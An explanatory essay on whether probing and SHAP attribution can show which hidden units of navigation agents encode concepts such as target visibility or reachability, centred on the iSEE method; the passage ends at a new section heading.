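# Can probing show which hidden units of an embodied agent encode a concept?

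## What it means to say that a hidden unit encodes a concept

An embodied agent is a trained system that perceives and acts in a physical or simulated space, such as a household robot or a program that steers a virtual camera through a virtual flat. Most such agents today are neural networks. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the agent behaves well, and nobody decides in advance what each part of the network will do. The network's internal activity is easy to record but hard to interpret, so researchers search it for concepts, meaning properties of the agent or its surroundings that people can name and measure, such as the distance to a target or whether the target is in view. Some researchers also link concepts to single hidden units. A hidden unit is one coordinate of the network's internal activity, a single number at each time step. A unit attribution is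 the claim that a particular hidden unit encodes a particular concept. "Encodes" can stand for at least three claims that need different evidence, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the agents work.

### A navigation agent, step by step

Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) introduced a probing method called iSEE in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* They trained navigation agents with a deliberately simple design in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. At each time step, the simulator renders the view from the agent's camera. A visual encoder, a convolutional neural network of the sort that recognises objects in photographs, condenses the image into a list of numbers. A smaller component turns the goal into a second list. Both lists enter a gated recurrent unit, or GRU. Despite its name, the GRU is a whole layer, with 512 hidden units, and serves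 as the agent's memory. A final linear layer computes a score for each action as a weighted sum of the 512 units' values, using learned weights. The scores determine how likely the agent is to take each action, such as moving forward, turning or stopping.

The memory works by partial overwriting. For every hidden unit, the GRU computes a candidate value from the new input and from the previous activity of the layer, then mixes this candidate with the unit's old value:

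$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,c_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the unit's value at step $t$, $c_t$ is the candidate, and $z_t$, the gate, is a number between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step. A gate near 0 leaves the unit's value almost unchanged, and a gate near 1 mostly replaces it with the candidate. An agent can therefore retain information about something it passed fifty steps ago. Whatever the camera or the past contributes to the next action has to pass through this layer's 512 values, so the layer is a natural place to look for concepts.

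Reinforcement learning sets the weights by strengthening behaviour that earned reward. It never assigns a meaning to any individual hidden unit.

### Two tasks and two scores

In ObjectNav the agent must find an object of a named category, such as a refrigerator, in a room or building it has not seen before. In PointNav it must reach given coordinates, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west of where it started. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) defined both tasks for a working group that wanted comparable results across laboratories. ObjectNav requires recognition and search. A PointNav agent usually receives continual updates on its position relative to the goal, so the distance to the target may be one of its inputs, and finding that distance in its memory is not very surprising.

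The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent ends close enough to the goal. Anderson and colleagues insisted that the agent must also signal that it has finished, because wandering past the target does not show that the agent detected it. The distance threshold varies, so success rates from different papers are not always comparable. *Stubborn* (2022) uses a threshold of 1 metre and a limit of 500 steps on ObjectNav, whereas *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022) uses a threshold of 0.36 metres.

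The second score, success weighted by path length or SPL, also takes account of detours:

$$\mathrm{SPL} = \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_N}{N}, \qquad e_i = s_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{d_i}{p_i}\right)$$

SPL is the average of a score $e_i$ over $N$ episodes. In each episode, $s_i$ is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 otherwise, $d_i$ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and $p_i$ is the length of the path the agent took. Anderson and colleagues show that an agent that succeeds in half its episodes, always by the shortest path, has an SPL of 0.5, as does an agent that always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary. The same SPL can result from different faults, which is a reason to read it alongside the success rate.

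The better of the two ObjectNav agents that Dwivedi and colleagues trained had a success rate of 0.458 and an SPL of 0.23, while the PointNav agent with the same kind of encoder reached 0.925 and 0.755. Dividing SPL by success rate gives the average efficiency of the successful episodes, about 0.50 for ObjectNav and 0.82 for PointNav. Part of that gap arises because SPL measures efficiency against the shortest path. *StopWatch* (2026) points out that an agent could plan this path only if it already knew the goal's location, and in a search task it has to discover that location first.

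### Probes, and why simulators suit them

A probe is a separate model trained to predict a concept from recorded hidden activity. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method in language research, gives the standard formulation. The original model $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output, $f_l(x)$ is its activity at layer $l$, and the probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to some property $z$. To probe a navigation agent, researchers run it through a number of rollouts (complete runs through a task) and record its 512 hidden values and the true state of the concept at every step. They then fit the probe on some of the rollouts and test it on the rest, without changing the agent. The simplest probe is linear, with one weight per hidden unit. More flexible probes, such as collections of decision trees, can also pick up combinations of units.

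A concept is decodable when the probe predicts it better than suitable baselines on new data. Without baselines, it is hard to judge a probe's score. Belinkov, for example, asks whether a hypothetical probe's score of 87.8 is high or low. If the target is out of sight in 95% of steps, a rule that always answers "not visible" is right 95% of the time without any access to the agent.

Probing requires labels, which people often have to supply in language research. A simulator can provide them automatically because it places every object and computes every collision. At each step, it can output the target's distance and direction, how many pixels of the image the target covers, which nearby spots are free of obstacles, and whether the agent has been in its current location before. The agent receives almost none of this information directly.

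The recorded variable has its own definition, which may differ from the everyday meaning of the word. AI2-THOR marks an object as "visible" only if it is in the field of view and within 1 metre of the camera. A lamp in plain sight across the room is therefore not "visible", and a probe for visibility is partly a probe for distance.

### Where the naming of units comes from

Neuroscientists named single cells long before anyone probed a navigation agent. The best-known example is the place cell, a neuron in the hippocampus that tends to fire only in select locations within a given environment (*Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*). *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* reports place-like units in networks built for object recognition and never trained to navigate, and argues that such labels mislead. One reviewer of that paper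 replied that "place cell" describes the observation that a cell fires in certain areas and need not imply anything about the cell's function. That seems the right way to read the label, though readers usually read more into such labels.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) made the practice systematic in artificial vision. It took the regions where each unit's activity was in its top 0.5% across a large set of images, and compared them with regions that people had labelled "lamp", "wheel", "sky" and so on. It named each unit after the concept with the best overlap, provided the shared area exceeded 4% of the combined area, which is a low threshold.

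They also tested whether individual units match human concepts better than arbitrary mixtures of units do. In one layer, they replaced the 256 units with random rotations of them, which are mixtures that together preserve all the information. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. In that network, at least, there was a reason beyond convenience to examine units one by one.

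### Three claims in one sentence

If a paper reports a "target unit" in an agent's memory, a reader may take this to mean that target visibility can be decoded from the layer, that this information is located in that unit, or that the agent uses this information.

Decodability is a property of all 512 numbers taken together. A probe that beats its baselines on new rollouts is good evidence only of decodability. Probing measures whether information is available, not whether it plays a causal role, a distinction that *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats as well established. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that a layer may hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation accesses. The survey lists "the model uses P" among the conclusions that probing alone cannot support.

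To locate a concept in a hidden unit is to claim that the unit, taken by itself, tracks the concept. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) comes fairly close to establishing such a claim. Its PointNav agents had no camera, only a sense of their own movement. A linear probe on the 3,072 units in an agent's memory detected with 98% accuracy whether the last action had ended in a collision, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers retrained the probe with a penalty that favours small and zero weights and kept only the ten units with the largest weights, accuracy was still 96%. This narrows the search to ten units, but it does not establish that any one of them would be enough alone, or that the other 3,062 lack the information.

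A network uses information about a concept if altering that information changes what the agent does in the way the concept predicts. Neuroscience offers a clean example. Research on place cells had been mostly correlational until Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) intervened on the cells directly in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*. Their mice ran along a virtual track and had learned to lick for sugar water in one zone of it. The researchers identified place cells for that zone and activated them with light before the mice reached it. The mice licked more at that point, as if they were already in the zone. Activating cells for the start of the track did not increase licking, and neither did activating a larger number of neurons that were not place cells.

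A made-up PointNav agent with only four hidden units shows that some of the three claims can be true when others are false. Units 1 and 2 hold the distance and direction to the goal, and the agent's actions depend only on these two units. Unit 3 is +1 in bright rooms and −1 in dim ones. Unit 4 has the same value as unit 3 when a door is in view and the opposite value when no door is. Half the rooms are bright, and a door is in view half the time in both bright and dim rooms.

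The concept "a door is in view" is then perfectly decodable from the layer, because a door is in view exactly when units 3 and 4 agree. But the concept is not located in either unit. Unit 3 tracks brightness, and a probe that receives only unit 4 does no better than chance, since unit 4 is +1 equally often with and without a door. The agent does not use the concept either. The action layer gives units 3 and 4 a weight of zero, and units 1 and 2 do not depend on them at later steps, so overwriting both with any values would not change the agent's path. Ranking units by their importance to the probe would still put units 3 and 4 tied at the top, because the probe fails equally without either. Someone relying on that ranking might well conclude that unit 3 detects doors, even though it tracks brightness.

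Information can even reach the model's output scores without affecting which answer the model gives. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example in which a model picks whichever of two answers has the higher score. The first score is always 0, and the second is −2 or −1 depending on a hidden label. The label can be read exactly from the second score, but the model always gives the first answer.

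### Ablation

The invented agent's weights can be inspected, and most of them are defined to be zero. But a trained network has far too many weights, nearly all of them nonzero, for anyone to tell by reading them whether the network uses a particular unit. Researchers usually ablate the unit instead, which means overwriting its activity while the network runs and observing what changes. For a navigation agent, they typically measure changes in the success rate, the SPL or the episode length.

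The experimenter must replace the unit's value with another, and there are three common choices. Zero ablation sets it to 0, as Li and Subramani (2026) did with components of language models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* Mean ablation sets it to its average over recorded data, and Dwivedi and colleagues used the average over the training episodes. Resample ablation sets it to its value on another input, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) recommends repeating this with many inputs and averaging the effects.

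A drop in the success rate after a unit is ablated indicates that the agent depended on the unit for something, but not necessarily for the concept the unit is named after. An agent that has lost its information about the target should walk past the target or fail to stop, rather than, for instance, start bumping into walls. What evidence would justify saying that a concept can be decoded from an agent's memory, that it is located in one particular unit, and that the agent uses it?

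## From recorded activity to a ranking of units: the iSEE method

Dwivedi and colleagues built iSEE to find out which concepts an agent's memory holds and which of its 512 hidden units hold them. They recorded the units' activity, fitted one probe per concept, and ranked the units by how much each one changed that probe's predictions.

### Recording along someone else's path

People steered the camera through the simulated rooms, and Dwivedi and colleagues forced each agent along the same paths while recording its activity. At every step the network received the image and the goal and updated its memory as usual, but the simulator carried out the human's action instead of the agent's. The researchers fitted the probes on 59 episodes of about 480 steps each and validated them on another 42 of about 470 steps, giving roughly 28,000 training samples and 20,000 validation samples. Each sample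 consists of one step's 512 values and the simulator's labels for that step. AllenAI's public code repository, *iSEE*, includes the recorded activity and the labels.

These counts somewhat overstate the amount of data. Consecutive steps usually show almost the same view, and the memory carries over between them, so 28,000 samples from 59 paths contain much less information than 28,000 independent observations would.

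Forcing makes agents comparable because every agent, trained or untrained, sees the same images in the same order with the same labels. Without forcing, an untrained agent might spend a whole episode turning on the spot, and a probe fitted to its activity could do badly only because the agent had seen so little.

Forcing the agent along human paths also doesn't alter the activity recorded at each step. The GRU receives the image and the goal but not the agent's previous action, so its activity would have been identical if the agent had chosen the same moves itself. Forcing does change the mix of situations in the data. An agent stuck behind furniture would produce hundreds of steps with a blocked view, whereas a person steers away after two or three. The probe learns from the units' averages, ranges and correlations, which all depend on that mix, so a ranking of units computed on human paths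 may differ from one computed on the agent's own rollouts.

### How a boosted tree predicts

The probe is a collection of decision trees. A decision tree is a series of comparisons, each between one hidden unit's value and a threshold. For example, a probe for target visibility might have a single tree that uses only two units, A and B. The first comparison uses unit A. If A is low, the score is 0. If A is high, a second comparison uses unit B, and the score is 30 if B is low and 90 if B is high.

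One such tree is usually too weak, so the software library that iSEE uses, XGBoost, adds up the scores of many:

$$\hat{y} = f_1(x) + f_2(x) + \dots + f_K(x)$$

Here $x$ is the list of 512 values at one step, $f_k(x)$ is the score from tree $k$, and $\hat{y}$ is the prediction. As XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* explains, training adds one tree at a time, keeping the existing trees and fitting the next one to reduce the remaining error. The term "gradient-boosted" refers to this process.

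The trees in iSEE have a depth of 10, so a sample passes through at most ten comparisons per tree, and each tree can have up to 1,024 endpoints. If the training samples were spread evenly, each endpoint would receive about 27. A probe this flexible can partly memorise its training paths, so only its scores on the validation episodes count as evidence that a concept is decodable.

Dwivedi and colleagues chose trees because trees do not assume a linear relation between the units and the concept, and because each unit's credit can be computed exactly for them. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, which iSEE draws on for its attribution method, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) give some evidence for the first reason. They took real health records with 79 features and invented an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the dependence on body mass index less linear, a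 linear model put more and more weight on irrelevant features, while boosted trees kept to age and body mass index. The linear model did this even at levels of non-linearity where it was still as accurate as the trees.

That result may not carry over to hidden units. Lundberg and colleagues recommend trees for data whose features are individually meaningful, such as blood pressure or age, but iSEE is supposed to find out whether hidden units are individually meaningful. Each comparison in a tree concerns one unit, so a tree can capture a concept that corresponds to one unit with a single comparison but needs a great many if the concept is spread over a weighted mixture of fifty units. A tree probe is therefore biased towards explanations that involve only a few units, even when the network does not store the concept that way.

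### Sharing out one prediction

Once the probe is fitted, iSEE computes a SHAP value for every unit at every step. The idea comes from Shapley values in game theory, which divide the winnings of a team among its members. Start with the probe's average prediction, when none of the units' values is known. Then reveal the values one at a time and credit each unit with the change in the expected prediction that follows. The change depends on the order, so average over all orders:

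$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\left[\,f_x(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - f_x(P_i^R)\,\right]$$

$M$ is the number of units, here 512, and $R$ runs over all $M!$ orders in which they can be revealed. $P_i^R$ is the set of units that come before unit $i$ in order $R$. $f_x(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the values of the units in $S$ for sample $x$ are known.

Suppose that, in the made-up probe, A and B are each high in half the samples, independently of each other. The four combinations are then equally common, and the average score is (90 + 30 + 0 + 0)/4 = 30. When both units are high, the score is 90, which is 60 points above the average, and these 60 points are to be divided between A and B.

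With neither A nor B known, the expected score is 30. If A is revealed first and is high, the expected score is halfway between 30 and 90, which is 60, so A is credited with 30 points. Revealing that B is also high raises the score from 60 to 90, so B is credited with the other 30. If B is revealed first, the score is 90 half the time and 0 half the time, or 45 on average, so B gets 15 points. Revealing A then raises the score from 45 to 90, so A gets 45. Averaged over the two orders, A gets 37.5 points and B gets 22.5, which add up to the total rise of 60.

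The same calculation for the other combinations gives:

| Unit A | Unit B | Score | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | 90 | +37.5 | +22.5 |
| high | low | 30 | +22.5 | −22.5 |
| low | high | 0 | −37.5 | +7.5 |
| low | low | 0 | −22.5 | −7.5 |

The positive and negative credits in each column cancel, so each column averages zero. iSEE ranks the units by their average absolute credit, which is 30 for A and 15 for B, so A ranks first.

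Averaging over orders avoids an error made by an earlier method, which followed only the order in which the tree makes its comparisons. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, compared two small trees that predict the risk of a disease from fever and cough. Cough matters more in the second tree than in the first, yet the earlier method gives it less credit there. This cannot happen with SHAP values, which are the only additive credits that always sum to the prediction, give nothing to a feature that never changes the expected prediction, and never go down when a feature's contribution goes up.

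The calculation as written is infeasible for 512 units, because $2^{511}$ sets of other units might precede a given unit. Lundberg and colleagues found a shortcut for trees that keeps track of all these sets at once. The number of operations per tree grows with the number of endpoints times the square of the depth, which is on the order of 100,000 for a full tree of depth 10. SHAP values for trees are "exact" in the sense that the averaging has no sampling error.

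### What counts as an unknown unit

The formula needs the expected prediction when some units are unknown, and there is more than one way to calculate it. *Explainable AI for Trees* uses what is now called the path-dependent variant by default. When this calculation reaches a comparison on an unknown unit, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training samples that went down each. The interventional variant instead fills in the unknown units with values from a set of background samples, regardless of the known units' values.

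If the units are independent, the choice makes no difference to the example. But the hidden units of a GRU receive the same image and feed into one another, so many will be correlated. Suppose A and B are both high in 40% of samples and both low in another 40%. In 10%, only A is high, and in the remaining 10%, only B is high. The probe's scores do not change.

There is also a second tree that gives exactly the same scores as the first, but compares B before A. If B is low, it gives 0 or 30 depending on A. If B is high, it gives 0 or 90. No test on data could distinguish the two trees. Their average absolute SHAP values are nevertheless different:

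| Variant | First comparison in the tree | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | A or B | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| Path-dependent | A | 34.5 | 12.3 |
| Path-dependent | B | 24.6 | 24.0 |

In the path-dependent variant, A is either almost three times as important as B or nearly tied with it, depending on which unit training happened to put at the top of the tree. For samples in which both units are high, the order reverses between the two trees. A gets 42 points and B gets 9 with the first tree, while A gets 19.5 and B gets 31.5 with the second.

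Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, proved that this can happen in general. They also showed that the path-dependent values can still differ from the interventional ones even with unlimited samples. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) adds that the path-dependent values also don't match the true conditional expectations they were meant to estimate. The quantity that the exact algorithm computes therefore depends partly on how the tree was built.

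The instructions in AllenAI's repository do not specify which variant iSEE used. They mention a script that finds the most relevant units for a concept and draws a SHAP plot, and they credit SHAP for code. In the SHAP software, the variant depends on whether the user supplies background samples. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022), which appeared a few months after iSEE, notes that the interventional variant is the default when background samples are supplied. SHAP's older documentation lists the path-dependent variant as the default without them. The simplest way to call the software is to pass it only the fitted trees, so the path-dependent variant seems more likely for iSEE, though this is a guess. Anyone repeating the analysis could compute both variants and check whether the same units rank highest.

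Rankings can also differ between attribution methods. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (cited in Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*).

### What the probes found

For the ObjectNav agent with a ResNet (a standard type of image-recognition network) as its visual encoder, one of the decodable concepts was front reachability, meaning whether the agent could stand on the spot two grid steps straight ahead. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with the true label and an ROC AUC of 0.75. The ROC AUC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen step where the spot was reachable than to one where it was blocked, so guessing would give 0.5. The result is clearly above chance but moderate,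 since a straight-line fit to the probe's output accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the label.

Target visibility and visit history (whether the agent had been at its current location before) were also decodable. Visit history is more interesting because a single image does not normally show it. The agent's memory retains either something about earlier places or something else that tends to go with having been there.

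Dwivedi and colleagues compared these scores with two untrained baselines, which have the same architectures as the agents but random weights, and probed them in the same way. AllenAI's code covers two architectures, the ResNet and a smaller convolutional network, and compares each trained agent with the untrained network of the same architecture. The comparison is demanding because random weights scramble the input without erasing its information, and a flexible probe can often recover part of it. If the probe predicts a concept better from the trained agent, then training made that concept easier to recover.

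Using the ranking, Dwivedi and colleagues associate unit 10 with target visibility and unit 402 with an obstacle ahead, which is the reverse of front reachability. The ranking alone is not enough to label unit 402 this way. Averaging absolute SHAP values discards their sign, so a unit active in front of obstacles can have the same rank as one active in front of open floor. The sign is visible in the plots that accompany the ranking, where each dot is one step, positioned by the unit's SHAP value and coloured by its activity.

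A unit can rank high without being a good detector by itself. In the invented four-unit agent, units 3 and 4 indicate a door only in combination. Suppose a probe outputs 1 when they agree and 0 when they do not. Revealing the value of either unit first leaves the expected prediction at 0.5, and revealing the other then moves it to 1 or 0. Each unit therefore gets an average absolute credit of 0.25, and both rank first.

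Lundberg and colleagues also define SHAP interaction values, which can reveal such cases by separating what a unit contributes by itself from what it contributes jointly with another. For units 3 and 4, the separate contributions are zero and the joint one accounts for everything. There are 130,816 pairs among 512 units, but a researcher who wants to name one unit needs only the 511 pairs that include it. A simpler check would be to fit a new probe on unit 10 alone and see how well it predicts target visibility.

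The average can also rank a good detector too low. Lundberg and colleagues point out that a feature with low overall importance may be decisive for particular individuals. Suppose the target is visible in 5% of steps. A unit that adds 40 points in those steps and nothing elsewhere has an average of 2, so it ranks below a unit that shifts the score by 3 points, up or down, at every step. The top-ranked unit for one of iSEE's concepts, unit 311, was almost constant.

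### Whose reliance the ranking measures

SHAP values describe the probe. They measure how far a unit's value moved the probe's prediction, whether or not that prediction was right. The probe for front reachability is often wrong, and SHAP divides its wrong predictions among the units just as completely as its right ones. Moving the probe toward a wrong prediction therefore raises a unit's rank.

The SHAP software can also divide the probe's error, instead of its prediction, among the units, which would show whether a unit makes the probe better or worse. Lundberg and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. One feature, a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, improved the predictions at first. After a few years the treatment's duration had changed, and the feature made the predictions worse, though the model still used it. Analyzing the probe's error on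 the validation episodes would suit iSEE's question better than the standard ranking does. According to SHAP's current documentation, this analysis requires the interventional variant.

But even a perfect account of the probe would leave out the agent's behaviour. Suppose someone replaced the weights of the agent's final layer, which scores the actions, with random numbers after training. The agent would act senselessly. On the forced paths, however, its actions have no effect, and the GRU does not receive them as input, so the GRU would receive the same images and produce the same 512 values at every step. The probes fitted to those values would be the same, so units 10 and 402 would keep their places in the ranking.

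The ranking therefore contains no information about how the final layer uses any unit. Sarpong and Commey argue that most attribution methods measure associations relative to some reference distribution, and that these become causal effects only under assumptions that authors rarely state. The gap between association and causal effect is wider than usual for iSEE, because it explains the predictions of a separate model that never controlled the agent. Dwivedi and colleagues then ablated highly ranked units in the running agent, and the results of that experiment, unlike the ranking, depend on how the agent uses those units.

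## Features that occur together with the concept

Dwivedi and colleagues associate unit 10 with target visibility and illustrate it with two moments from an episode in which the target is a bowl. The unit's value is negative when the agent faces the bowl from about 3 metres away and positive when the agent is about 1 metre away. The bowl counts as visible only within 1 metre, so the visibility label may well have changed between the two moments. But the distance changed too, so a unit that tracked only distance, or how much of the image the bowl fills, could behave in the same way.

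A companion of a concept is a feature that tends to occur together with it. Embodied data contains many companions because a single movement changes many things at once. If the concept is "the target is visible", its companions include the target's size, distance and position in the image and the agent's likelihood of stopping, because an agent that has spotted its target usually turns and walks towards it. The time since the start of the episode is also a companion, since targets tend to come into view late.

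Skilled agents make the problem worse. Dwivedi and colleagues note that such agents vary their paths little, seldom collide and rarely revisit a place. Partly for this reason, the researchers used paths taken by a person, whom they encouraged to explore whole rooms, collide on purpose and return to earlier places. This probably weakened some associations, but not the one between visibility and distance, because the visibility label depends on distance.

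### Scoring well without the concept

Suppose the agent is within 1 metre of the target in 120 of 1,000 recorded steps. In 100 of those 120 steps it faces the target, so the target is visible, and in the other 20 it faces away. One hidden unit is +1 whenever the agent is within 1 metre of the target and −1 otherwise, regardless of where the camera points.

A probe for visibility that uses only this unit is right in 980 of the 1,000 steps and has an ROC AUC of 0.99. Always answering "not visible" would be right in 900 steps. SHAP would correctly attribute the probe's predictions to this unit, and a researcher might then call it a visibility unit, although it encodes distance. The mistake shows up only if the probe is tested on just the 120 steps within 1 metre. The unit has the same value in all of them, so the ROC AUC falls to 0.5.

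Not even a perfect score excludes a companion. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short proof. Let $T$ be 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, let $N$ be the same for a companion, and let a probe compute

$$s = T + \alpha N, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

Every case with the concept scores at least 1, and every case without it scores at most $\alpha$, which is less than 1. The probe therefore ranks every case with the concept above every case without it, as a probe that computed only $T$ would, but its score also changes whenever the companion changes.

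Klein measured this effect in probes on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. One concept was whether a restaurant review is positive about the service, and the companion was whether it is positive about the food. Klein trained the probes on reviews in which the two agreed 90% of the time, then tested them on pairs of reviews that differed only in their opinion of the food. For the Qwen probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best, changing the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. Accuracy did not reliably predict which probes were least affected, and its rank correlation with sensitivity to the companion ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across the settings Klein tried.

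The probe's training data mattered more than any natural link between first-person wording and negative sentiment. In ordinary product reviews, people write "I" and "my" about equally often whether they are pleased or not. But when Klein selected training reviews so that first-person wording went with negative sentiment, the probes learned that association. Balancing the training data removed most of the systematic effect. The co-occurring features that iSEE's probes learn therefore depend partly on the human paths.

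### Probes that never saw the concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how well a probe can detect a concept using only the features that occur together with it. They used a ResNet and 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings. For each kind, they trained an ordinary linear probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. They then collected 50 images without the object that the probe had wrongly classified as containing it. They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary images without the object, so none of its training images contained the object it was supposed to detect.

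On balanced test images, where guessing gives 50%, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time on average and the second probes 74%. A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activity, so the two probes can also be compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The paired probes had an average similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often share a room, had a similarity of 0.44.

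Images synthesised to activate the probes give some idea of what the probes had learned. The ordinary probe for cars responded to road and vegetation. Many probes for buildings put weight on the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

The similarity of 0.62 somewhat overstates the case, because the procedure picks images that the first probe already scores highly. The second probe therefore partly relearns the first one's direction, whatever that direction represents. Some false positives may also contain parts of the concept, such as the wheels of a lorry. Ordinary probes do capture something of their concepts. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues calculated the effect of shifting the network's activity along the "dog" direction, the predicted probability of a dog breed rose about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% expected for an irrelevant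 direction. The experiment does show that an accuracy of 81% doesn't reveal how much of the score comes from the dog and how much from the lawn.

The probes in iSEE had far more samples and far fewer units than these image probes, which reduces the risk of accidental patterns. This doesn't help when another feature occurs with the concept in every room.

### How strong an association a probe can tolerate

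In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject, and varied how often two of these properties, such as positive sentiment and a scientific subject, occurred together. Linear probes on two language models identified the properties about equally well until the correlation between them reached 0.5, and then got worse. If two properties always occur together, no method can separate them without further assumptions, although in principle a few exceptions are enough. The 90% agreement in Klein's restaurant reviews corresponds to a correlation of 0.8, well above the level at which these probes started to get worse.

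The researchers also used sparse probes, which can rely on only a limited number of features. The features came from sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activity as a longer list of values, few of which are active at a time. Most features were informative about only one property, while the models' own hidden units were less specific. Still, sparse probes generally kept improving until they used about ten features. When the researchers increased the value of the best feature for one property while the model ran, unrelated properties often changed as well. A feature can therefore look specific to one concept in recorded data and still affect several when changed.

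A network can also represent two concepts in nearly the same way if they often occur together in its training data. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) trained image networks on versions of an artificial dataset that differed only in how often red and triangles occurred together. In the version with the strongest association, the directions for "red" and "triangle" were nearly as similar as two estimates of the direction for a single concept. An attribution method then gave "red" a misleadingly high importance for a class of images that did not depend on colour. Similarly, if an agent is trained only in homes where every refrigerator is in a kitchen, its training gives it little pressure to represent the two separately, and balancing the probe's data may not be enough to separate them afterwards.

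### What the PointNav agents' memory had picked up

On ObjectNav, Dwivedi and colleagues could predict reachability well only from their better trained agent, and their predictions were better for ground in front of the agent than behind it. This is what one would expect if the information came from a forward-facing camera. On PointNav, they could predict reachability well in every direction, including directly behind the agent, and from untrained agents too.

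Besides a camera, the PointNav agents have a simulated GPS and compass that update them on the target's distance and direction. To find out which source was responsible for the probing results, the researchers disabled one at a time and probed the agents again.

In the first test, random noise replaced the GPS reading, leaving only the image. The forward bias returned, with reachability easier to predict inside the field of view than outside it. Training on PointNav did not improve the prediction for the agent with a ResNet encoder. The "untrained" version of that agent has random weights in its memory, but its ResNet had already learned to recognise objects in photographs, which was evidently enough for the prediction. The untrained version of the smaller network had random weights in its encoder too, and front reachability was harder to predict from it than from its trained counterpart.

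Dwivedi and colleagues then restored the GPS reading and replaced the image with zeros. This made the ground behind the agent the easiest to predict. The agent may have just crossed that ground, which can sometimes be inferred from the GPS readings. If the target lies straight ahead and the distance to it falls by one step's length, the agent must have moved forward from the spot one step behind it, so that spot is free. If the distance falls this way twice in a row, the spot two steps behind is free as well. The readings contain no comparable clue about the ground ahead. They offer this as a possible explanation for some cases, and it fits the pattern well.

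Even a random, untrained memory can register whether a reading has been rising or falling, because its units' gates differ. Some units mostly reflect the latest reading, while others blend it with earlier readings. The difference between the two kinds of unit indicates the direction of change, and a probe can detect it.

"The ground behind is reachable" and "the agent has just walked forwards" therefore occur together, and a probe for the first can succeed by detecting the second. Collisions and revisited places also occur together with patterns in the GPS reading. Bumping into a table leaves the reading unchanged, and returning to a spot with the same heading repeats an earlier reading. With the image set to zeros, both concepts were slightly easier to predict from the untrained agents than from the trained ones. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that PointNav does not require this information,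 in which case the agents may have lost some of it during training.

### Place cells in networks that never navigate

In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) apply similar reasoning to named units. They moved a camera through part of a virtual laboratory and fed its images into networks built for object recognition, some trained on photographs and some with random weights. Linear decoders predicted the camera's location, heading and distance from the nearest wall far better than fixed guesses, even at locations they had not been fitted on.

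The researchers then classified the units of these networks by criteria that neuroscientists use for place cells, head-direction cells and border cells. Many units met at least one definition, and most of those met more than one. When the researchers excluded the units that best fitted a definition and refitted the decoders, the predictions hardly got worse, which suggests that other units carried the same information.

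The likely reason is that what the agent sees depends on where it is. A unit that responds to a dark vertical edge is active wherever such an edge is in view, and those positions form a patch on a map of the room. The patch may qualify as a place field by the usual criteria.

eLife published the study unrevised, together with three reviews and a provisional response. One reviewer suspected that the walls of this particular room were unusually distinctive, and pointed out that rodents' spatial cells keep working in the dark, whereas units driven by images should fall silent. Another objected that the networks had in effect learned a spatial task, because the decoders were fitted to reduce spatial error. That objection seems weak, since only the decoders learned anything and the networks stayed as they were.

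The third reviewer's criticism is harder to answer. Most of the place-like units also depended on heading, so they looked more like detectors of a wall seen from a certain angle than like rat place cells, many of which do not depend on heading. More generally, besides showing that a simple explanation exists, one has to show that real recordings are no better than it predicts. The reviewer added that decoding a position from many weakly tuned units is not surprising, and that a claim about spatial cognition would need a network that navigates and loses that ability when someone disables the units.

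Luo, Mok and Love replied that they had not proposed a model of the brain. They offered the networks as a null hypothesis to rule out before announcing a new cell type, and planned further tests with blurred images and different rooms. The study holds up on that narrower reading, and it applies directly to iSEE. A unit in an agent's memory that resembles an obstacle detector is interesting only if it resembles one more closely than the best units in an untrained or unrelated network do.

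### What an untrained baseline can and cannot rule out

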